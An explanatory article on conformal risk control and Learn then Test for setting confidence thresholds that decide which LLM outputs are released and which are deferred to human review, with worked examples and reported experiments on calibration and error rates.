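# Conformal risk control for deferring LLM outputs to human review, and its failure under distribution shift

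## Sending uncertain LLM outputs to human reviewers

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a setting for a machine-learning system, so that its average loss stays within a limit the user sets. For a large language model (LLM), that setting can be a confidence threshold. Outputs that score above the threshold are used without review, and a human reviewer checks the rest.

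LLM outputs need human review because a wrong one often looks just like a right one. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the examples of an LLM that extracts the wrong medication from a clinical note or the wrong account number from a financial filing, with nothing downstream to flag the mistake. Reviewing every output would catch most such errors but lose much of the labour the model saves, while reviewing none would let them all through. An operator would rather review only some outputs and hold errors to a rate chosen in advance, which raises the question of whether that rate can be achieved.

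### From input to release or review

An LLM receives an input, such as a clinical note, and writes an output, such as a list of the drugs prescribed in the note. A scoring rule gives the output a confidence score s, where a higher score should mean that the output is more likely to be right. If s is above a fixed threshold λ, the system accepts the output, releasing it without review. Otherwise it defers the output to a human reviewer. Raising λ sends more outputs to reviewers and releases fewer errors.

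Suppose the model processes 1,000 notes and gets 120 wrong, a base error rate μ of 12%. At some threshold the system accepts 700 outputs, an acceptance rate of 70%, and defers the other 300. Of the 120 errors, 21 are in the accepted outputs and 99 are in the deferred ones. The accepted errors make up 2.1% of all inputs (the overall error rate) and 3% of accepted outputs (the accepted error rate). An operator who asks for "at most 2.5% errors" therefore has to say which rate they mean.

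Some systems send uncertain cases to a stronger model before sending them to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used LLMs to judge other models' answers and passed a comparison to a more expensive judge whenever the cheaper one was unsure. Their cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement with human raters while judging almost 80% of cases, on a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. How to handle the remaining cases gets less attention. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sets thresholds for when a judge should commit or abstain, but leaves the design of the human review open.

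### Where the score comes from

Four kinds of score are common. Token probability is the likelihood that the model assigned to the words it produced. Agreement is the share of samples from the same prompt that give the same answer. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. A verifier score is the grade that a second model, or a second call to the same one, gives the finished answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a version that uses the probability the verifier assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

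None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is right. An LLM generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.36. Because this product shrinks as outputs get longer, practitioners often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.95. The score therefore depends on the convention used, and under either one it reflects how likely the wording is more than whether the output is true. Agreement between samples is also an imperfect measure. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples gets a perfect agreement score.

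The kinds of score also disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A score is calibrated if, among outputs that score 0.9, about 90% are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three scores for the small model GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the model's own true-or-false verdict, but stated confidence gave the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. With only 50 questions, these differences are within the noise, so the experiment does not show which score is best. Its results on competition mathematics are more worrying for anyone who wants to set a threshold. The model got almost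 every problem wrong, and its stated confidence was usable on only 3 of 50 problems, where it averaged 0.92.

### Why "90% confident" is not an error rate

Kotte found that models' confidence can differ widely from their accuracy. Across six open-weight models and eight datasets, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while average loss ranged from 3% on extracting fields into a structured format to 80% on open factual questions. The models were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong, where operators most need a warning.

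These were fairly small models, but larger ones have the problem too. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked fifteen commercial models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% every time scores 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. The best two scored 0.103 and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The questions were deliberately awkward (one asks for the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*), so the scores are weak evidence about routine document work. The spread between models matters more, because an operator who swaps one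 model for another also changes what "90%" stands for. Further training of the same model can also change it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' descriptions of themselves consistent with their behaviour, cites evidence that calibration can degrade after reinforcement learning.

Even if scores are perfectly calibrated, the error rate among accepted outputs depends on the mix of scores above the threshold, which an operator cannot determine from any single output's score. Suppose the operator accepts every output scoring above 0.9, and these outputs score either 0.92 or 0.99. If the two scores are equally common, the error rate is 4.5%. If nearly all the outputs score 0.99, it is close to 1%.

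Thresholding, however, does not need calibrated scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that a score only has to rank outputs coherently. Squaring every score, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.81 but changes no decision if the operator also squares the threshold. A good score ranks most errors below most correct outputs, and the operator can then measure the error rate at each threshold on labelled cases. Ranking can still fail when scores cluster. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so moving the threshold λ between those clusters would hardly change what the system accepts.

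### Why tuning by eye is not enough

If an operator raises λ until errors look rare on a small set of labelled test cases, the chosen threshold may look safer than it is by luck. Suppose a threshold has a true accepted error rate of 8%, and 100 test outputs clear it. The chance of seeing five or fewer errors among them is about 18%, so nearly one operator in five would estimate the error rate at 5% or lower. Trying successive values of λ and stopping at the first that looks good makes the problem worse, because each new value is another chance of a lucky count. The data used to pick the threshold also cannot serve as an independent check on it.

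In Kotte's experiments, rules of thumb for abstaining missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Kotte's certified thresholds allow a similar failure probability, 10%, but the operator sets that limit beforehand. A rule of thumb's record on past settings doesn't limit its probability of failing in the next one.

### What a guarantee consists of

To get such a limit, the operator needs a calibration set of n cases that were not used in training and for which someone has established the right answer. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), give about 1,000 cases as a reasonable size for most purposes.

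The loss measures the harm done on a single case. Here it is usually 1 for an accepted wrong output and 0 otherwise. A deferred output has a loss of 0 because the reviewer is assumed to correct any error. Other tasks need a finer scale. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of a tool for reading brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal result has a loss of 0.1. The risk is the expected loss on a new case at a given threshold λ. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is the overall error rate. The target α is the highest risk the operator allows. The operator can't observe the risk directly, only the average loss on the calibration set, so a method with a guarantee has to choose λ with enough margin for the difference between the two.

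*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains two terms often used to describe these guarantees. A finite-sample guarantee holds at whatever n the operator has, not only as n approaches infinity. A distribution-free guarantee does not assume that the cases come from a distribution of a particular shape, such as a bell curve. The guarantees hold even if the model is poor or the score ranks cases badly, but the threshold then rises until the system defers nearly everything, which takes up reviewers' time. Bates and colleagues note that the training data may also differ from the cases in deployment, as long as the calibration cases do not. This is useful for LLMs because few operators know what their model was trained on.

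A "distribution-free" guarantee still requires one assumption, which is exchangeability. The calibration cases and the next deployment case are exchangeable if every order in which they might have come is equally likely, as with cards in a well-shuffled deck. The deployment case is then no more likely to be a bad one than any calibration case, even though it comes last.

This kind of guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single output. Shafer and Vovk (2007) illustrate this with a bet in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. Before any data come in, someone with a valid 95% method can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on its next prediction, but they may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the particular case. Similarly, a 2% error rate among accepted outputs does not mean that each one is 98% likely to be right. Of every 100 accepted outputs, 96 could be easy cases that the model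 always gets right and 4 could be hard cases that it gets wrong half the time.

### From the reject option to conformal risk control

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting inputs and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also credits Chow with a version in which the designer assigns penalties to errors and rejections and minimises the total. Both versions require the underlying probabilities, which no one knows for an LLM. The penalties are also hard to set, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

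Setting a target error rate avoids having to decide how much worse an error is than a deferral. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its current name, selective classification, and described the system they wanted, which would meet a target such as "2% error" while answering as many cases as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv called this a "dial" and built one for image classifiers. Their method sorts labelled cases by score, searches for a threshold, and applies an exact binomial bound to the errors above it. When they set a 1% error target on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the classifier accepted 79% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They had randomly split one pool of images into the set used to choose the threshold and the test set, so both sets had the same distribution.

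From 1998 onwards, Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators separately developed conformal prediction. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the true answer with a probability that the user chooses. A version from 2002 calibrates on held-out cases without retraining the model, which makes the approach practical for models as large as LLMs.

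Bates and colleagues (2021) extended this kind of guarantee from missing the true answer to more general losses. In their procedure, the user also chooses a failure probability δ, and the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024) drops δ and bounds the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. The method applies to any bounded loss that never rises as the system grows more cautious. The loss for deferral qualifies because raising λ can turn an accepted error into a deferred one but never the reverse.

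In one test, on finding tumours in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α at 10% of tumour pixels missed and repeated the calibration over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so many single splits exceeded 10%. An operator who calibrates only once could therefore exceed the target. Random splitting also keeps the cases exchangeable, which a live stream of inputs may not be; *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* lists this as an open limitation of its own guarantee.

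## How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Conformal risk control looks for the lowest threshold whose average loss on the calibration set, plus a margin for the case that comes next, stays within the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases at threshold λ, and B is the largest loss that a single case can have. The smallest such λ gives reviewers as little work as the target allows. If no λ satisfies the inequality, the system defers everything.

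The left-hand side is the average loss over the n calibration cases and one unseen case, which is assigned the worst possible loss, B. With the 0-or-1 loss, B is 1. If k wrong calibration outputs score above λ and are therefore accepted, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 999 labelled outputs and sets α at 5%. The base error rate is 25%, so about 250 of the outputs are wrong. Under the condition (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05, the system can accept at most 49 of these. The operator lists the wrong outputs from highest score to lowest and sets λ at the score of the fiftieth. Since the system accepts an output only if s > λ, it defers the fiftieth wrong output and accepts the 49 above it.

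Suppose that 400 calibration outputs, right and wrong together, score above this λ:

| | Accepted | Deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 351 | 398 | 749 |
| Wrong | 49 | 201 | 250 |
| Total | 400 | 599 | 999 |

The overall error rate on these cases is 4.9%, and reviewers receive 60% of the outputs, about two-thirds of which were already right. The error rate among accepted outputs is 49/400, or 12%, which the rule does not limit. The number of accepted errors, 49, follows from n and α alone, while the number of accepted outputs, 400, depends on the score. A score that ranked outputs better would put more right ones above the fiftieth wrong one, so the system would accept more outputs at the same overall error rate. If the base error rate were 4%, only about 40 outputs would be wrong, and the system would accept everything.

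The margin B/(n + 1) is 0.1 percentage points here, but it grows as the calibration set shrinks. With 99 cases it is 1 percentage point. With 18 cases it is 1/19, or 5.3%, so even a threshold that lets no errors through misses a 5% target, and the system has to defer everything. An operator needs at least 19 cases for a 5% target, 99 for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target.

### The premises

Conformal risk control guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α, provided six premises hold. An operator can satisfy some of them by design.

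The calibration cases and the next deployment case must be exchangeable. Sampling LLM outputs at random does not break exchangeability. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that if the inputs are exchangeable, and the system generates and scores each output independently in the same way, then the scored outputs are also exchangeable. The operator therefore has to calibrate with the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as the deployed system.

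The loss must have a known upper limit B. A 0-or-1 loss always has one, but a higher limit requires more calibration cases. For the brain-scan tool from the previous section, a missed stroke has a loss of 100. If the operator wants an average loss of at most 0.05, 999 calibration cases are too few, because the margin alone is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The operator would need at least 1,999.

The loss on each case must never rise as λ rises, which is true here as long as deferred cases incur no loss. This condition also holds when errors vary in severity. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an indicator of whether the system acts on an output by a severity between 0 and 1, and this product cannot rise as the gate gets stricter. The rule can fail badly when the condition doesn't hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily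 close to B, whatever the target. A reviewer who sometimes replaces a right output with a wrong one could break the condition.

The loss must also be right-continuous in λ, meaning that its value at any threshold matches its value just above that threshold. The system therefore accepts an output when s > λ, not when s ≥ λ. For a wrong output with a score of 0.8, this rule gives a loss of 0 at λ = 0.8 and at every higher threshold. If the system accepted at s ≥ λ instead, the loss would be 1 at λ = 0.8 and 0 at every higher threshold, so there would be no lowest safe threshold.

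The theorem requires a loss of at most α at the highest threshold, where every output is deferred, so that the operator has at least one setting that is certain to be safe. A reviewer who corrects every error meets this requirement by bringing the loss to zero.

Finally, the operator must fix the score before looking at the calibration labels. If they try twenty scoring rules on the calibration set and keep the one that accepts the most outputs, part of its advantage over the others is probably luck, as with a threshold tuned by eye. The same applies to a prompt edited until the calibration results look good.

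### Why the rule works

The proof compares the operator's threshold, λ̂, with a threshold, λ*, that could be computed only by someone who also knew the right answer for the next deployment case. λ* is the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Such a threshold exists because the loss is zero when the system defers everything. Right-continuity ensures that the average is at most α at λ* itself, not only just above it.

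The operator does not know the loss on the next case, so they assume it equals B, the upper bound on the loss. Any threshold that passes the operator's test therefore also keeps the pooled average within α, so the operator's threshold λ̂ is at least as strict as λ* (λ* ≤ λ̂). Because the loss never rises with λ, the next case's loss at λ̂ is no greater than at λ*.

The remaining step is to show that the expected loss at λ* is at most α. The value of λ* depends only on which cases are in the pool, not on their order. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the one that came last. The expected loss of the last case at λ* is therefore the average loss over the pool, which is at most α. In the worked example, λ* lets through at most 50 wrong cases from the pool of 1,000, so the chance that the last case is one of them is at most 5%. This step also requires a score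 fixed in advance. If the operator had tuned the score on the first 999 cases, swapping one of them with the last would change the scores, and the cases would no longer be interchangeable.

This argument holds for any given pool, so it also holds on average over all the pools that might have arisen.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, under some extra conditions, the rule keeps the expected risk from falling far below the target. The risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 4.8% in the worked example. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger requirement than exchangeability. Losses must not be negative, and the probability that a case's loss jumps at any given threshold must be zero, which in practice rules out tied scores. An implicit condition is that accepting everything would exceed the target. If the base error rate is 2%, for example,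 the risk cannot be 4.8% at any threshold.

For a 0-or-1 loss, Chen and Li derive the exact expected risk. If scores never tie and the pool contains enough errors, it is (n + 1)α, rounded down to a whole number, divided by n + 1. In the worked example this is 50/1,000, exactly the target. Ties lower the expected risk. LLMs often repeat the same few confidence values, so suppose that 40 wrong outputs score above 0.95 and another 30 score exactly 0.95. The system has to accept or defer those 30 together. Accepting them would let through 70 errors, so it defers every output that scores 0.95, including the correct ones. The guarantee still holds, but the error rate is about 4% and reviewers get more work than a 5% target requires.

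### Expected risk and realised risk

In the guarantee, "expected" means averaged over the random draw of calibration cases, the next case, and any randomness in the model's sampling. If a thousand operators each drew their own 999 calibration cases, set their own threshold and processed one new case, on average no more than 50 of them would release a wrong output. A real operator, however, applies a single threshold to every case that follows. The long-run error rate at that threshold, called the realised risk, can be above or below α.

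For a 0-or-1 loss, the spread of the realised risk follows from a standard result about ranked random numbers. For each wrong calibration output, consider the share of all future inputs that would produce a wrong output with a higher score. Right outputs can never cause a loss, so they can go at the bottom of the ranking. If the cases are independent and the scores do not tie, these shares behave like the smallest of 999 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The operator has set λ at the fiftieth wrong output, so the realised risk behaves like the fiftieth smallest of those numbers. That quantity has a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950. Its mean is 50/1,000, or 5%, and its standard deviation is

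√(50 · 950 / (1,000² · 1,001)) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a realised risk between 3.7% and 6.4%. Nearly half give one above 5%, and about 8% give one above 6%.

The spread shrinks with the square root of n. At the same target, it is about 2.2 points with 99 calibration cases and 0.2 points with 9,999. The image experiments of Angelopoulos and colleagues show a similar pattern, although their tasks and losses also differed. The standard deviation was 1.1 points in the tumour test, which used 1,000 calibration cases, 0.5 points in a test with 4,000, and 0.1 points in one with 30,000. Their one language experiment, on answering open questions, used 2,500 calibration cases. The average loss was 29.96% against a target of 30%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

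### The objection that an operator calibrates only once

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has criticised conformal guarantees for averaging over data that the user will never see. According to Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), he argues that such averages are often not very useful, and that users need a very large calibration set to be highly confident about the particular result they get. He also objects that the guarantees blur the difference between the probability that the algorithm is correct and the probability that the prediction is correct, and that researchers care too much about having a guarantee and too little about whether the result is useful.

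The guarantee bounds the risk averaged over calibration sets, so the risk from any one set can exceed the target. With a 5% target, the smallest allowable calibration set has 19 cases, and the rule then permits no calibration errors. The expected risk is at most 5%, the same guarantee as with 999 cases, but about one in seven calibration sets of 19 cases gives a threshold with a realised risk above 10%.

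Hullman accepts the limitations Recht describes but doesn't think they settle the matter. She compares them to the familiar complaint that a confidence interval's guarantee also applies to the method and not to the particular interval, and argues that the value of an uncertainty estimate depends on the decision and on the alternatives. In a later post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), she lists as a misconception the claim that conformal methods can only give guarantees averaged over calibration sets and test points.

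Some guarantees do apply to a single calibration set, such as the one from Bates and colleagues, which has failure probability δ. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, proves that even the ordinary conformal method comes near its target with high probability, given the user's calibration data. Learn then Test, a related method, can also certify the accepted error rate.

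An operator can calculate how much stricter the threshold must be to give this extra assurance in the example above. If the threshold lets k wrong calibration outputs through, the chance that its realised risk exceeds 5% equals the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in 999 independent cases with an error rate of exactly 5%. For k = 49 this is about 48%. To get it below a failure probability δ of 10%, the operator has to reduce k to 40, which lowers the expected risk to 4.1%. The stricter threshold defers nine more wrong calibration outputs, along with all the correct ones that scored between the old threshold and the new one.

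Angelopoulos and colleagues prefer the average version partly for this reason. Its gap below the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for high-probability methods shrinks only as 1/√n. They also argue that non-statisticians can interpret a guarantee with a single number more easily than one with both α and δ. These are good arguments for a team that recalibrates often on fresh data, since thresholds that are too high and too low will roughly cancel out over time. If a team calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year, Recht's objection is hard to answer without a high-probability guarantee, and giving up nine errors out of 49 in this example seems reasonable to get that guarantee.

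Another approach, from Pang and colleagues, makes the threshold less variable by dividing the calibration set into batches and taking a randomly weighted average of the losses in each. On a set of ambiguous questions, this gave steadier thresholds than the standard rule. However, the margin then depends on the number of batches, not the number of cases. With 50 batches it is 1/51, which uses up about 2 percentage points of a 5% target.

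### Tail-CRC: one answer, one score

Chen and Li recently tested the rule on LLM outputs with their method, Tail-CRC. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per problem. At the lower limit, the unmodified models ran out of tokens before answering 88% to 99% of problems. Chen and Li therefore cut the models' reasoning short about halfway, to leave room for an answer, and trained them under this constraint with a reward for correct answers only. They then froze the models and calibrated a threshold for releasing answers. The system withholds the remaining answers instead of sending them to a reviewer, but the loss is the same.

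Tail-CRC's confidence score needs only one generated answer per problem, whereas scores based on agreement need several. It uses each token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.3. Tail-CRC averages the largest 10% of the surprises in the text that the model writes after its reasoning ends, and releases the answer if this average is low enough. The confidence score s is the negative of this average.

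Scoring the whole passage helps because a model can be almost certain of the final number after an uncertain derivation. For the 8B model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the whole-passage score ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time at the lower token limit, compared with 63% for a score based on the final answer alone. Focusing on the largest surprises mattered less, since a plain average over the same passage ranked answers about equally well across the mathematics experiments.

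On Omni-MATH, Chen and Li used 300 problems for calibration and 300 for testing, and set α to 6.5%. Since 301 × 0.065 is 19.565, the rule allows 18 wrong calibration answers, and the expected risk is at most 19/301, or 6.31%. On DAPO, whose problems mostly have whole-number answers, they used 500 problems for calibration and 500 for testing. The table gives right and wrong answers as a percentage of all test problems, averaged over two training runs. The remaining problems had no released answer.

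| Problems | Model | Token limit | Wrong, before → after calibration | Right, before → after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 8B | 4,000 | 30.3 → 5.8 | 29.3 → 16.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 8B | 8,000 | 41.8 → 6.5 | 38.8 → 18.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 4B | 4,000 | 9.8 → 3.7 | 25.3 → 17.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 4B | 8,000 | 12.8 → 5.8 | 30.5 → 24.3 |
| DAPO | 8B | 4,000 | 18.9 → 7.1 | 41.4 → 33.9 |
| DAPO | 8B | 8,000 | 26.4 → 5.9 | 57.5 → 39.1 |
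| DAPO | 4B | 4,000 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 47.9 → 47.9 |
| DAPO | 4B | 8,000 | 6.3 → 6.3 | 57.6 → 57.6 |

Where the models made many mistakes, calibration removed most of them, but it also removed many right answers. The 8B model lost more than half of its right answers on Omni-MATH at the higher token limit. The 4B model made so few errors on DAPO that the rule accepted everything. In one row, the error rate after calibration was 7.1%, above the 6.5% target. The guarantee permits this for a single calibration set and test set.

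The Omni-MATH results are stronger evidence than the DAPO results because Chen and Li generated all the Omni-MATH answers before opening the calibration labels and fixed the thresholds before releasing the test labels. On DAPO, they turned to the new score only after an earlier one, based on the final answer alone, had missed its targets for the 8B model. All the figures in the table come from calibrating and testing on the same kind of problem. Thresholds carried over from DAPO to Omni-MATH controlled errors less well.

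To check the average, Chen and Li pooled the calibration and test problems and randomly re-split them 2,000 times. For the 8B model at the lower token limit, the mean error rate on Omni-MATH was 6.31%, equal to the theoretical bound. On DAPO it was 6.41%, against a bound of 32/501, or 6.39%, a difference well within simulation noise. The standard deviations were 1.6 and 1.2 points, down from 2.7 and 2.6 with only 50 calibration problems. These standard deviations include random variation from both the calibration and test halves, so they are larger than the spread of the realised risk alone.

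Individual results were much less consistent. The error rate on the test set met the target in 28 of 36 settings on Omni-MATH (nine models, two token limits, and targets of 6.5% and 10%). That is more than the theory predicts, since a test of 300 problems should meet the target only a little over half the time if the model makes enough errors for the threshold to matter. But some of the models made few errors even without deferral, and all 36 settings share the same problems, so the count is weak evidence of how often a new operator would succeed. With the earlier score on DAPO, the error rate exceeded both of the study's main targets in 37% of 5,000 random splits.

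The procedure also worked on programming problems after Chen and Li recalibrated it on 300 of them. At the higher token limit, the 8B model's wrong submissions fell from 11.8% to 4.8%. At the lower limit, they fell only from 8.3% to 7.3%, again above the target. The two training runs produced only 21 and 26 wrong programs in the calibration set, so a threshold at the nineteenth wrong program depended heavily on which problems the set contained. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean rate of wrong submissions was 6.3% at both limits.

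The guarantee assumes that the score is fixed in advance. In an exploratory test, Chen and Li used the same calibration data to choose what share of the largest surprises in the model's full text to average and to calibrate the threshold. For the 8B model on DAPO at the higher token limit, right answers rose to 47.4%, from 37.8% when the share was fixed at 10% beforehand. Wrong answers also rose, from 5.2% to 7.3%, above the 6.5% target. The guarantee no longer applied, but a single split is not enough to show that choosing the score this way caused the overshoot. An operator can keep the guarantee by choosing the score on a separate set of labelled cases.

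## Error among all inputs and error among accepted outputs

In the worked example, which had a 5% target, the 49 accepted errors are 4.9% of all 999 inputs but 12.25% of the 400 accepted outputs. The acceptance rate links the two figures:

accepted error rate = overall error rate / acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is at most 1, so the accepted error rate is never lower than the overall rate, and the gap widens as the system defers more. If the system accepts 10% of outputs and the overall error rate is 5%, half the accepted outputs are wrong.

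A system can even meet an overall error target when most of the outputs it accepts are wrong, provided it defers almost everything. Suppose a model is most confident when it is mistaken. Conformal risk control still sets λ at the fiftieth wrong output, counting down from the highest score. If only 16 right outputs score above that point, the system accepts 65 outputs and defers 934. The wrong outputs it accepts make up 4.9% of all inputs but 75% of accepted outputs.

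The gap is also large in practice. When Chen and Li calibrated their 8B model on Omni-MATH at the lower token limit, about 26% of accepted answers were wrong, although the error rate among all inputs was only 5.8%. On programming problems at the higher limit, where the model was more accurate, the error rate was 8.1% among accepted answers and 4.8% among all inputs.

### Which rate an operator needs

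*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends the overall rate for an operator with a fixed budget for total harm. If a system processes 10,000 notes with an overall error rate of 5%, it releases about 500 errors, however many notes it accepts. A company that pays compensation for each error can plan around that number, and may not care whether the errors are among 9,000 accepted outputs or 1,000.

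The accepted error rate matters more to people who act on individual outputs. A clinician reading an LLM's radiology report knows that the system released it, so how far to trust it depends on the error rate among released reports. Bai and Jin recommend controlling this rate for such reports, at a level set by experts. If the clinic's own staff make errors in 5% of reports, a system whose released reports are wrong 12% of the time makes those reports less reliable, even if its error rate among all inputs is 4.9%.

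An operator who limits the error rate among accepted outputs also limits the error rate among all inputs. If at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong and the system accepts outputs for 40% of inputs, then at most 2% of all inputs result in an accepted error. Limiting the rate among accepted outputs usually requires a stricter threshold, which sends more outputs to human review.

### Why conformal risk control does not limit the accepted rate

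Raising λ can only reduce the number of accepted errors, but it also reduces the number of accepted outputs. If it removes right outputs faster than wrong ones, the accepted error rate rises. Here is an example with 200 inputs:

| Threshold λ | Accepted | Wrong | Overall error rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 8 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 2% | 20% |

The stricter threshold halves the error rate among all inputs but more than doubles the error rate among accepted outputs. This could happen if the model assigns high confidence scores to its answers on a type of question that it consistently misinterprets.

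A limit of α on the error rate among accepted outputs can still be written as a limit on an average loss over all cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses a loss of 1 for an accepted wrong output, 0 for an accepted right output and α for a deferred one. If the system accepts a share p of inputs and a share e of all inputs are accepted errors, the average loss is e + α(1 − p). This is at most α exactly when e/p, the error rate among accepted outputs, is at most α. But when λ rises enough to defer a right output that was previously accepted, the loss on that output goes up from 0 to α. This breaks the premise that no case's loss rises with λ, so the proof of conformal risk control no longer applies.

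Angelopoulos and colleagues suggested a general repair for such losses, replacing each case's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. The repair does not work here because every correct output would have a loss of α at every threshold, so the average could never fall below α. Once the rule adds its margin for the next case, no threshold passes and the system defers everything.

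Angelopoulos (2026) keeps the original loss and limits how far the risk can exceed the target. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration set is at most α. Let K be the largest number of places that this threshold moves in the ranked list of cases when one case is removed. The expected loss is then at most

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration cases, a 5% target and an average K of 3, the excess is at most about 0.6 percentage points. K tends to be small when the score ranks outputs well, because the error rate then crosses the target only once. The loss is an average over all inputs, so the excess must be divided by the acceptance rate to get the excess among accepted outputs, which is 1.4 points at 40% acceptance. The paper mistakenly applies the undivided excess to the accepted error rate. The operator has to estimate the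 average K by resampling the calibration data, so the result is approximate and not strictly guaranteed.

### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors proposed in 2021, uses a hypothesis test for each threshold. The operator starts by assuming that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that the error rate among accepted outputs is above α, and certifies the threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption implausible.

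In fixed-sequence testing, the operator lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at any labels. At each threshold, they count the accepted calibration outputs, m, and the wrong ones among them, k. They calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in m independent cases if the true error rate were exactly α. If this probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and the operator moves to the next. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

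The table shows how such a scan could go in the worked example, with α at 5% and δ at 10%:

| Threshold λ | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.96 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% | Pass |
| 0.94 | 250 | 7 | 2.8% | 6.5% | Pass |
| 0.92 | 300 | 14 | 4.7% | 46% | Stop |

At λ = 0.92 the observed error rate is below 5%, but if the true rate were 5%, we would see so few errors almost half the time. The operator therefore uses λ = 0.94. Compared with conformal risk control, the system accepts 250 calibration outputs instead of 400 and releases 7 errors instead of 49. Reviewers get 75% of the outputs instead of 60%.

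Testing many thresholds, as an operator does when tuning by eye, normally makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. Stopping at the first failure prevents this. The scan reaches the strictest unsafe threshold on the list before any other unsafe one, so it can certify an unsafe threshold only if that one passes. The chance of it passing is at most δ, so the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold is also at most δ.

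Kotte points out that this argument doesn't require the error rate to fall steadily as λ rises. An unusual bump in the error rate may stop the scan early, which adds review time but doesn't reduce safety. The test requires independent draws from one distribution; exchangeability isn't enough.

### How many accepted cases the test needs

A threshold can fail the test even with no errors if it has too few accepted cases. With no errors among m accepted cases, it passes a 5% target at δ = 10% only if 0.95^m is at most 0.1, which requires at least 45 cases (0.95^45 ≈ 0.099). The minimum rises to 77 cases with one error and 105 with two. For a 1% target, the operator needs at least 230 accepted cases with no errors.

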